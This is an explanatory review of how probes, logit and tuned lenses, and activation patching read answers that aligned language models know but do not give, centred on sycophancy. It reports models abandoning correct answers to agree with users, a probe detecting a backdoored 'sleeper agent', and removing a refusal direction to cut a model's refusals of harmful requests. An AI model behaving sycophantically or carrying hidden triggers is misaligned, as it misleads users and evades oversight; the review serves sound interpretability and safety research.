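# Probing and layerwise readouts of knowledge retained inside aligned language models

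## What does it mean for an aligned model to know an answer it does not give?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Companies train such networks further to make them helpful, agreeable and safe assistants, but these assistants sometimes give wrong or evasive answers to questions that they answer correctly under other conditions. Researchers have therefore begun to look for the correct answers in the numbers the network computes before producing its output.

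Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) give a simple case in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, receives a science question with four options, of which (D), helium, is correct. The model picks (D) when the prompt contains only the question and the options. When the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", the model picks (B), hydrogen, even though its parameters are the same in both runs.

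Chen and colleagues provide good evidence that the model knew the answer was helium in the run without the opinion, but their test doesn't show what happened to that knowledge in the run with the opinion, when the model answered hydrogen. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a model can also favour a particular letter. To guard against both problems, they swapped the letters of the correct option and each wrong option in turn, then did the same with the texts, and kept a question only if the model followed the correct text every time.

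### Base models and post-training

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the network receives the opening of a passage and assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the training algorithm then adjusts its parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. By training on a large part of the internet, the model learns to produce fluent text. It also learns facts about elements, capitals and poets, because they help it predict the text. But the training rewards accurate prediction whether or not the text is true, so where the text repeats a common error, the model learns to predict the error.

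Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an aligned model, one that behaves as an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Training on preferences often follows. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a recipe in which crowd workers compare responses and mark the one they prefer, a second network (the preference model) learns to score responses the same way, and reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards responses that score highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers replace the human judgments with AI ones. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate preference model.

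*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the aims of post-training, including following instructions, telling the truth, refusing harmful requests and expressing a suitable degree of confidence. Teaching the model new facts about the world is not high on that list. Researchers generally assume that factual knowledge forms in pretraining, the base model's next-token training, and persists afterwards. This assumption is reasonable but needs checking, and much of what follows depends on it.

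Post-training also gives the model a conversational format, with markers that distinguish text from the user, the assistant and the developer's instructions. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) point out in *Not Just RLHF* that a sentence's role changes both its form in the input and how the network processes it. A base model has no such convention, so "I believe the answer is (B)" is a line in a document, and nothing specifies who "I" is. Comparing a base model with its aligned version on the helium question therefore requires rewording the prompt, which can itself change the answer.

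### From tokens to an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's vector separately. Herrmann and Levinstein use the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The model predicts the next word only from the vector for the last token, "in", so any information about New Orleans that it uses must reach that vector by the final layer.

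The vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer is a hidden state. Layers add to it and do not start afresh:

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state entering layer l, a(l) is what attention adds to it, and m(l) is what the MLP adds. The sequence of hidden states across the layers is the residual stream. Because each step is an addition, what an early layer writes can persist through many later layers, but a late layer can also cancel it. An answer that forms halfway through the layers might therefore remain in the final hidden state, or later contributions might erase it.

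After the last layer, the model rescales the last token's hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all tokens. To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the network again. In the helium case, the prompt ends with the start of the assistant's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token has to be a letter and the four logits for A to D can stand for the model's answer.

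The logit margin is the difference between the logits of two competing answers, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If, for example, the plain question gives D a logit of 6 and B a logit of 4, the margin is 2 and D is about 7.4 times as probable as B. If the user's opinion then raises B's logit by 3, the margin becomes −1 and B is about 2.7 times as probable as D. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) calls the starting lead the gap and the amount the opinion takes off it the push. The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the gap. The same opinion may therefore overturn a loosely held answer but not a firmly held one, so a count of changed answers doesn't separate the strength of the opinion's effect from the firmness of the original answer. A correct answer that loses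 may also have lost narrowly, so the output probabilities can contain information that the displayed answer does not, even without examining the hidden layers.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy usually means agreeing with a user's stated view even though it is wrong, as in the helium example. Sharma and colleagues used the word more broadly, for seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In one of their examples, now a standard type, an assistant that correctly names John Donne as the author of a poem will discuss it as Sylvia Plath's if the user attributes it to her.

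The word covers at least two situations, which Yao and colleagues distinguish. In one, the prompt contains a claim beside the question, as in the helium case, and the model defers to it. In the other, the model has already answered, and it gives up its answer when the user objects, perhaps with no more than "Are you sure?" If the user doesn't name an alternative, the model has to find a replacement itself. There is no reason to assume that one mechanism produces both. The pressure can also come from sources other than the user. Kumarappan and Mujoo use a question about what Kant says can be called good without qualification. The model correctly chooses "a good will" until the prompt includes statements from several other language models that the answer is "right action".

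The term "sycophancy" suggests a motive, but that motive is disputed. In the common account, raters like to hear that they are right, the preference model learns this during post-training, and the assistant learns it from the preference model. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this account puts too much weight on the user's approval. A model should revise its answer when the prompt supplies a correction from a textbook or a database search. They think a sycophantic answer comes from the same process, except that the model gives the user's unsupported assertion far too much weight. The model cannot check the claim against the world because it has only its parameters and its prompt.

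If the model is giving in to please the user, we would expect its original answer to remain intact somewhere in the network. If it has taken the user's claim as evidence, its best answer given that prompt may really have become hydrogen, and helium is what it would have answered to a different prompt. We therefore need to specify the prompt when we describe what a model knows.

### Lost, suppressed or never there

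A wrong answer from an aligned model has three possible explanations. The knowledge may be lost, meaning that the base model had the fact but post-training changed the parameters enough to erase it. It may be suppressed, meaning that it is still in the network but does not control the output. Or the base model may never have learned the fact because the training text mentioned it too rarely.

The helium case is easy to settle. The same parameters give the correct answer once a single sentence is removed, so the knowledge has not been erased, and the letter and text swaps make a lucky guess unlikely. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) provides an even clearer example in arithmetic, where models that reject a false sum accept it when the user endorses it. It is harder to tell what an aligned model knows when it fails under every wording anyone tries.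 If its base model answers correctly, post-training has removed either the fact or the access to it. If the base model also fails, the fact may be missing from both models, or both may hold it in a form that neither puts into words. Outputs alone cannot distinguish the possibilities in either case, so one has to examine the model's internals.

Even "suppressed" is ambiguous, because a fact can be stored in the parameters without entering the hidden states of a particular run. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) contrasts two accounts of a model that agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In the first, blind agreement, the network does not distinguish the user's false belief from a true one while it composes its reply. In the second, it registers the error, but later components produce agreement anyway. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025)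 likewise describes an override of learned knowledge in the deeper layers. The strict form of this hypothesis, late-layer override, is that the middle layers favour the correct answer and later layers replace it. But a network would give the same wrong answer if the opinion steered retrieval towards hydrogen from the start, so that helium never came up.

Whether knowledge is hidden or erased affects how much work it takes to restore. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) raises this question about training meant to delete a skill, which might erase the capability or only "censor" the output. Work on forgetting suggests why the difference is large. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, model fine-tuning on new facts as two processes. One shifts all the old facts in a common direction, which hides them but keeps their arrangement intact;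 the other slowly erodes individual facts. The common shift can be undone all at once, whereas eroded facts have to be relearned one by one. In the artificial grammars of *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network relearns most suppressed rules much faster than a fresh network learns them, but this advantage disappears once the internal representations of the rules are lost. Neither study of forgetting concerns alignment training, so they show what can happen to a fine-tuned network but not what does happen to an assistant.

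The other reason this matters is that most tests of knowledge ask a question once and grade the reply. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) explain that this is a poor measure because the reply varies with the wording of the question and the method for picking tokens. Picking the most likely token at each step can produce a wrong answer even when the model gives a correct one a higher probability overall. A single reply can also overstate what the model knows, since a model that answers "NYC" might still reject "New York City". Gekhman and colleagues also raise a safety concern, that information a model holds but does not normally express may surface unexpectedly. Pandey sees an opportunity as well, because developers could monitor an internal signal that a statement is false.

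### Three senses of "know"

When researchers write that a model "knows" an answer it did not give, they can mean three different things, which philosophical work on representation helps to separate. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman takes no position on whether language models have beliefs or knowledge in the full human sense, and the three senses below do not require one either.

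An answer is **readable** if an outside observer can recover it from the hidden states, for instance with a small classifier (a probe) or by applying the model's output step to an earlier layer (a lens). This requires the hidden state R to carry information about the correct answer z, so H(z) − H(z | R) must be greater than zero, where H(z) is the uncertainty about the answer and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing R. The condition is weak because it doesn't require the model to use the information. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink the printer had in stock. An expert could identify the ink from the map, but no one uses that information to navigate.

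Information is **used** when the network's computation depends on it in a way that fits its content. Testing this requires an intervention, such as changing the part of the hidden state that supposedly represents helium and checking whether the output changes as it should. Herrmann and Levinstein make use one of their four requirements for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity. Use does not guarantee a correct output, since a network instructed to lie might draw on the correct answer in order to avoid it.

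An answer is **elicitable** if the model can be brought to state it, whether by rewording the prompt, sampling many replies, changing the hidden states during the run (steering) or training the model a little further. This sense of knowing matters most to a user, and it is the easiest to apply too broadly. A prompt that contains the answer doesn't elicit it, and enough retraining will teach a model facts it never had. A claim that an answer is elicitable is therefore worth little unless researchers report how much help the model received and whether that help could have supplied the answer.

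None of these guarantees the others. An observer may read an answer that the network never uses. A model may also state an answer that a given probe misses, because the network encodes it in a form too complicated for a simple classifier or computes it only while writing several sentences. In the helium case, the answer is elicitable, since the model gives it when the user's sentence is deleted. The model's reply cannot show whether the answer is readable while that sentence is still in the prompt, or whether the later layers use it there.

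## How can an answer be read from a model's hidden layers?

To find out whether "helium" can still be read from the hidden states when the prompt includes the user's opinion, a researcher runs the model on that prompt and saves the last token's hidden state after every layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so one question yields about 130,000 unlabeled numbers. A probe or a lens turns these numbers into an answer. Activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another, shows whether those states affect the output.

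### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a statement is true, the formula is

p = σ(w · h(l) + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h(l) is the hidden state at layer l, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a given state lies along it. For a question with four options, the probe has one set of weights per option, and softmax replaces σ.

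To fit the probe, the researcher gives the model many statements labelled true or false, saves the hidden states at one layer, and looks for the w and b that best predict the labels, without changing the model's own parameters. The usual method is logistic regression, which adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, often with a penalty on large weights. Repeating this at every layer shows how the probe's accuracy varies with depth.

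A simpler method needs no fitting. The difference-in-means direction is the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average for the false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

The score of a new statement is θ · h(l), and *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sets the cut-off halfway between the average scores of the two classes. The method works best on matched pairs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if every true statement has a false counterpart that differs in one word, the subtraction cancels whatever the two share.

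*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) gives a reason to prefer the cruder difference-in-means method for some purposes. Suppose a model adds (1, 1) to the hidden state for a true statement and subtracts it for a false one, while an unrelated feature, perhaps the statement's length, adds random amounts to the second number. The first number alone separates true from false perfectly, so logistic regression relies on it and finds a direction close to (1, 0). The difference in means is (2, 2), which points in the direction the model uses for truth, but the noise in the second number will cause some misclassifications. On the paper's real datasets, the two methods classified about equally well, but the difference-in-means directions had more influence on the model's output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore uses the plain difference to trace causes, and uses a version corrected for the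 spread of the data only to measure accuracy.

A single direction may not capture the whole signal. The medical study checks this by training a small neural network on the same layer, since a large improvement over the linear probe would mean that part of the signal is not linear. Researchers still usually prefer linear probes, because a powerful classifier might work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, advise using the simplest probe that works.

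### Testing a probe

The model in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* has 2,304 numbers in each hidden state. A linear classifier with that many weights can fit almost any labelling of 2,000 examples, even a random one, so its accuracy on its training examples means very little. Held-out testing avoids this problem by training the probe on one part of the data and testing it on another. The right way to split the data depends on the claim being tested. For example, if the same question appears in both parts with different wordings, the probe may have memorised the answer to that question. If the researcher picks the best of 32 layers by looking at the test results, that layer's score will be too high, so the layer should be chosen using a separate set of examples.

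Many studies report the result as an AUC, the chance that the probe gives a random correct item a higher score than a random incorrect one. If two correct items score 3 and 1 and two incorrect items score 2 and 0, the correct item scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 1 against 2), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC needs no cut-off, which is convenient but can hide a failure. If a change of prompt lowers every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but accuracy at the old cut-off may fall sharply.

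Researchers fit a frozen probe on one model or condition and apply it unchanged to another, whereas they retrain a refit probe on the new data. Barez and colleagues describe a frozen probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) successfully applied to a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues computed the difference in mean activations between "yes" and "no" replies to questions such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. The resulting direction detected the triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, although the examples used to compute it contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

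Kumarappan and Mujoo used frozen probes to study what happens to the answer about Kant when other models argue for a wrong one. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the correct letter from runs without pressure, then applied it to runs with pressure. If the pressure only weakened the information, accuracy should fall towards 25%, the rate for guessing among four letters. Accuracy below 25% means that the hidden state now indicates a wrong letter. At the final layer, accuracy was 19% when the user's message contained arguments for the wrong answer from three named models, and below 1% when the same arguments were presented as a software tool's output. On the Kant question, the probe gave the wrong letter a probability of 81%.

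These results show that pressure changes the hidden state, but they don't show that the correct answer is gone from it. Kumarappan and Mujoo kept only questions that the model answered correctly without pressure, so in the training data the correct letter was always the letter the model was about to produce. A probe could have learned to predict the model's output instead of the correct answer, and it would then flip when the output did. Refitting the probe on the pressured runs, with the correct letters as labels, tests whether a linear probe can still recover the correct answer. If the refit probe succeeds where the original fails, the information may have moved to a different direction in the hidden state. But the refit probe could also have learned a shortcut from the new data, so its success is weaker evidence that the model still represents the answer as it did before.

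### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labels and no training. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, introduced it in 2020 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The method takes the two operations that normally follow the last layer and applies them to an earlier one:

z(l) = U · Norm(h(l))

Norm is the final normalisation (rescaling), and U is the output (unembedding) matrix, which has one row for every token. The result z(l) is a full set of logits. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the reading as the token the model would output if it had to stop at that layer.

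*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) expresses the same idea in terms of the residual stream. The final state equals the hidden state h(l) at layer l plus everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets all those additions to zero. At the last layer there is nothing left to add, so the reading is the model's output. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the readings approached that output fairly steadily from layer to layer.

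For two competing answers, the lens gives a logit margin at every layer:

margin(l) = (u(D) − u(B)) · Norm(h(l))

Here u(D) and u(B) are the rows of U for the letters D and B. This has the same form as a linear probe without a constant, except that its direction comes from the model's output matrix instead of being fitted to labels. The lens therefore cannot learn the correct answers from a training set, but it also cannot adapt to a layer that stores them differently. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks such a margin in three aligned models. It subtracts the logit of the answer the user suggested from the logit of the answer the model gives without the suggestion. Kumarappan and Mujoo look for the layer where the wrong letter overtakes the correct one and stays ahead, which is layer 17 in the Kant example.

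The choice of tokens limits what any such margin can detect. Halfway through the network, the hidden state might already represent helium but not yet the fact that helium is option D, so a lens that compares only the letters would not detect the answer.

### An invented example

A made-up model with three numbers in its hidden state shows how a lens and a probe can disagree. The model answers questions with A or B, and in this example A is correct. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0) for B, and for simplicity there is no normalisation.

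At a middle layer, the hidden state is (2, 1, 2). The lens multiplies it by each unembedding vector and gets a logit of 2 for A and 1 for B. The margin is 1, so A has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. At the final layer, the hidden state is (1, 3, 2). The logits are 1 for A and 3 for B, so the probability of A falls to 12% and the model answers B. The lens readout suggests that the correct answer, A, was ahead at the middle layer and that later layers replaced it with B.

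The third number is 2 at both layers. Suppose it is always 2 when A is correct and −2 when B is correct. Both unembedding vectors have a zero in that position, so the third number affects neither logit and the lens cannot detect it at any layer, but a probe can. If the first two numbers have the same averages whichever answer is correct, the difference in means is (0, 0, 4), and the final state scores 4 × 2 = 8, above the cut-off of 0. The probe therefore identifies A as correct at the same layer where the model gives A a probability of only 12%.

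The two readings are compatible because a probe finds what an outsider can extract from the hidden state, while a lens finds what is already in the form that the output step uses. Neither shows whether the third number influences the choice between A and B.

### Why the logit lens can mislead in early layers

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents answers in the same way as the last one, but a network need not work this way. If the made-up model kept A's score in the second position until a late layer swapped the first two numbers, the lens would rank B above A before the swap, even though A had the higher score. Real networks seem to change their representations more gradually. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistical pattern of the hidden states drifts from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the end. A few extreme values that appear at only some layers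 can distort the reading further. The lens also leaves out any roughly constant amount that the later layers may add on every prompt.

The errors can be large. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the plain lens correctly decoded only about 5 to 8% of the middle-layer content, against 30 to 36% for a lens with a learned correction. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of the models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token. They also found that in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average probabilities the lens gave to tokens differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differ by 0.0068 bits.

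Failing to find the correct answer in the early layers is therefore weak evidence that it is absent. The network may compute the answer well before the layer where it takes on the output form and first appears. With the learned correction, *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* detected one computation, which leads from "best" to "worst", six layers earlier than with the plain lens.

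### What the tuned lens repairs, and what it doesn't

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to deal with these problems. It adds a learned correction for each layer before the usual output step:

z(l) = U · Norm(A(l) h(l) + c(l))

The matrix A(l) translates from the representation at layer l to the one that the last layer uses. The vector c(l) stands in for what the later layers add on average. Such a combination of a matrix and a constant is an affine map. To train it, the researchers run the model on ordinary text and adjust A(l) and c(l) to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final probabilities p and the lens's probabilities q:

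KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The model doesn't change. Training fits the lens to the model's own output, not to the correct answer, so it doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model would not output.

The correction greatly reduced the lens's bias and made its predictions more accurate in every model family that Belrose and colleagues tested. A lens trained on a base model also worked on an aligned one. They trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, keeping the learned corrections but using Vicuna's output matrix. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, this lens did about as well as one trained on Vicuna. On general text, the match with Vicuna's output worsened by at most 0.3 bits per byte. This suggests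 that fine-tuning left the relevant representations largely in place, at least in this pair of models. It also allows researchers to compare a base model with its aligned version through the same lens.

But training a lens to predict the final output can hide a late override. Suppose the later layers of the made-up model add (−1, 2, 0) on every question. A tuned lens can then match the final output exactly by learning c(l) = (−1, 2, 0) and leaving the hidden state otherwise unchanged. It converts the middle state (2, 1, 2) into (1, 3, 2) and gives A a probability of 12%, where the plain lens gave 73%. The apparent change of answer disappears, although the network is the same. A real tuned lens cannot reproduce the effect of the later layers so completely, but its training pushes it in that direction.

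In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues observed this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one prompt, the model had to identify a planet as Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards and ranked "Mars" lower. The plain lens produced meaningless word fragments below layer 58 but then showed both "Mars" and "red". Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the tuned lens recovered fewer of those steps than the plain lens. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the plain lens is very useful in the later layers despite its early noise, and that in their experience the tuned lens added nothing to the other lenses they tried.

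They also found that, in roughly the first third of the network, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage came from the constant c(l), so the lens was in effect ignoring the prompt and predicting tokens that are common in general. This complicates a result from *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), which applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B. More than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Gupta and colleagues took these early predictions to be the model's own guesses. In support, they showed that "the" remained a frequent early prediction when they cut its weight in the lens's training by a factor of 1,000, which counts against a simple training artefact. They also showed that the lens gives each token about the same average probability as the final layer does,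 but we would expect the same from a lens that ignores the prompt. The two groups studied different models, so Gupta and colleagues may still be right about theirs, but early tuned-lens readings need an independent check.

Gurnee and colleagues propose a replacement, the Jacobian lens. In place of the learned correction it uses a matrix J(l) that describes how a small change in the hidden state at layer l changes the final hidden states, at the same token and later ones, on average over a thousand texts:

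z(l) = U · Norm(J(l) h(l))

This lens recovered more intermediate steps than either of the others on all six sets of prompts. Removing or exchanging its directions also changed the model's answers more. Outside tests have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the paper's core claims held up on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, while *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* describes an unsuccessful attempt to replicate the work on the much smaller GPT-2. None of the sycophancy studies introduced so far used this lens.

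The choice of lens hardly matters for some questions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens in an analysis of yes-or-no questions and found no sign of a significant change, though the check used only 100 test prompts. A result about late-layer override is more convincing if it appears with both lenses, because their known errors differ. Both lenses can still reflect a preference unrelated to the question. Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B leaned towards option A in the middle layers of multiple-choice questions. Whenever A was correct and the model chose something else, that preference would look like knowledge that later layers had overridden. Swapping the letters, as Chen and colleagues did for the helium question, removes this confound.

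### Activation patching

Activation patching can show whether what a probe or lens detects affects the answer, which probes and lenses cannot do because they leave the network's computation unchanged. In the helium case, the researcher first runs the plain question, which the model answers with D, and saves the hidden states. The second run includes the user's opinion, and the model answers B. The third run also includes the opinion, but the researcher replaces the last token's hidden state at one layer with the saved state from the plain question, and the later layers continue from there.

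*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) measures the effect as the share of the original margin that comes back:

restored = (patched − opinion) / (plain − opinion)

Each term is the margin between the correct answer and its rival in the run of that name. In the earlier made-up helium example, the margin was 2 for the plain question and −1 with the opinion. A patched margin of 1.4 would mean that the patch restored 2.4 / 3, or 80%, of the difference.

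A high figure is not always informative, since copying the last token's whole state at the final layer restores everything because the next token depends only on that state. The layer where the figure begins to rise matters more. A patch at an early layer achieves little because attention in later layers can still bring in the opinion from earlier tokens. A patch made after the opinion has had its effect removes that effect, and little more of the opinion arrives in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that patching at layer 18 or later restored 96% of the lost probability of the correct answer, and they traced the damage to layers 14 to 18.

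Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying a state from the run with the opinion into the plain run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that this shows which changes are enough to break the behaviour, whereas copying from the plain run shows which states are enough to restore it. The two directions can give different results if the network has several ways to produce the same answer.

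Replacing a whole hidden state changes thousands of numbers at once, so it doesn't test the particular thing a probe has found. For that, the researcher changes only the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction w. Barez and colleagues describe two ways to do it. One copies that part from another run, and the other, amnesic probing, deletes it:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

In the made-up model, w is the third position, so deleting it turns the middle state (2, 1, 2) into (2, 1, 0). If the later layers add (−1, 2, 0) whatever the third number is, the final state becomes (1, 3, 0) and A stays at 12%, which means the network never used its record of the correct answer. Suppose instead that the later layers subtract half the third number from A's score and add all of it to B's. With the record in place, the final state is still (1, 3, 2). Without it, the later layers change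 nothing, the state stays at (2, 1, 0), and A returns to 73%. In that version, the network was using its record of the correct answer to choose the wrong one. The probe and the plain lens give identical readings in both versions, and only an intervention can distinguish them.

Interventions can be hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that if deleting a direction has no effect, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Patching or steering can also push the model into a hidden state that never occurs naturally, and its response may then be weak evidence of its ordinary behaviour.

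Patching is also useful for checking a lens. Gupta and colleagues took hidden states from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and copied them into runs on multiple-choice questions. After a patch in the early layers, Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter. After a patch in the later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative", even though the question offered only A to D. The tuned lens correctly predicted the layer where this switch occurred in Pythia-6.9B, GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B. For Llama3-8B, it put the switch later than the patching experiment did because it kept ranking "neutral", which was not an allowed answer, among the top choices.

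## Does the base model's knowledge survive alignment training?

A probe can find a fact in an aligned model only if the fact survives post-training. Du and colleagues tested whether facts survive by comparing two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with models trained from them. For each base model, they used the developer's finished assistant, labeled Instruct, and a version that other researchers had trained by supervised fine-tuning alone.

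### Where a fact takes effect

Du and colleagues used short test statements about cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words, each plainly true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that had the same number of tokens and differed only in its subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The prompt gave four labelled examples, then one of the two statements and the words "This statement is:", so that the model would continue with TRUE or FALSE.

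They then used activation patching: they copied the hidden state of one token at one layer from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and measured the logit margin between TRUE and FALSE. A large shift towards TRUE means the copied state carries information that separates the two statements. They repeated this for every token and layer and averaged the results over the pairs, which produced one map per model and type of statement.

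The maps were high at the subject (the city), the object (the country) and the last token, where the answer forms. For Llama, the correlation between the base and Instruct models' maps was between 0.98 and 0.998 on all seven sets of statements, and the range was almost the same for the supervised version. For Mistral's Instruct model, the correlation was also above 0.98. One of the seven sets came from the supervised fine-tuning data, to check whether facts that appear in post-training behave differently, and it gave the same result.

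The maps show where information about a fact travels during a run, not which parameters store it, because putting the early state for "Paris" in place of the one for "Seattle" is much the same as changing the word in the prompt. Du and colleagues' term "knowledge-storage locations" is therefore too strong. The correlations between maps also don't reflect the size of the effects, because the researchers first scaled each map to its own range and set everything in the lower half to zero. Post-training could have halved every effect without changing the correlation. Some individual points still differed by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

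The only clear exception was Mistral's supervised version on negated Spanish statements ("The Spanish word 'edad' does not mean 'clock'"), where the correlation with the base model was −0.08. This model gave TRUE an average probability of 78% on false statements, so there were few FALSE answers for the patch to change.

### Exchanging hidden states between the models

Two models could process a fact at the same tokens and layers but represent it differently. To check this, Du and colleagues copied hidden states from one model into the other. States from the base model's run on a true statement almost always moved the aligned model's answer on its false counterpart towards TRUE. States copied from the aligned model into the base model often failed to restore the margin between TRUE and FALSE. They concluded that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts usable and also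 develops new ones.

The first half of this conclusion has better support than the second. When a patch from the base model into the aligned model succeeds, it shows that the aligned model's later layers can still use what the base model computed. But when a patch in the other direction fails, it shows only that the base model's later layers could not use the aligned model's state, perhaps because of a change in scale or format unrelated to the fact. The paper also presents these results as heat maps without success rates, so it is hard to tell what rate "often" refers to.

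### Truth probes and steering

Du and colleagues also fitted difference-in-means probes for truth, using the last token's hidden state at layer 12 of 32 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. They trained each probe on five types of statement and tested it on a sixth. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two sets of probes on each Instruct model's hidden states. One set was fitted on the Instruct model, and the other was fitted on its base model and applied unchanged.

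| Test statements | Llama, own probe | Llama, base probe | Mistral, own probe | Mistral, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Spanish words | 95.2 | 98.9 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7 | 92.2 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8 | 96.5 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2 | 95.1 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5 | 80.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |

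For Llama, the base model's probe was always within four points of the aligned model's own. For Mistral, the gap reached 4.7 points, in favour of the base probe. The base probe can do better because neither probe has seen the test topic, and the base model's direction sometimes transfers better to a new topic. The largest loss from using a base probe was 2.3 points. The researchers excluded Mistral's supervised version because its probes did no better than guessing.

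The truth direction also affected the answers. Adding it to the hidden states should move the model's answer on a false statement towards TRUE, and subtracting it should do the reverse for a true statement. The measure for false statements was

effect = (P′ − P) / (1 − P)

where P is the average of the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, and P′ is the same average after steering. If P is −0.9 and steering raises it to 0.8, the effect is 1.7 / 1.9, or 0.89, and 1 would be a complete reversal. In Llama's Instruct model, its own direction had effects between 0.62 and 0.88 and the base model's direction between 0.66 and 0.90. The two never differed by more than 0.04 on the same set, and in Mistral by no more than 0.02. With either direction, Llama's Instruct model went from certainty that "The city of Paris is in China" is false to a 94% probability that it is true.

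The steering in that example made a model that had answered correctly give a wrong answer. This shows that both models use a similar direction when they judge a statement, but not that steering can recover an answer the aligned model had withheld.

Du and colleagues got a different result for refusal. They computed a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and in Llama the base model's direction had little in common with the aligned model's. Removing the aligned model's own direction lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction lowered them only to 95%. The difference was smaller in the much smaller Qwen-1.5-0.5B, where removing the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%. Post-training thus seems to have changed whether Llama refuses far more than how it represents the truth of simple statements. Post-training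 also changes the models' confidence, but Du and colleagues could not trace this to the last-layer neurons known to regulate it, since base and aligned models shared at least eight of the ten they identified.

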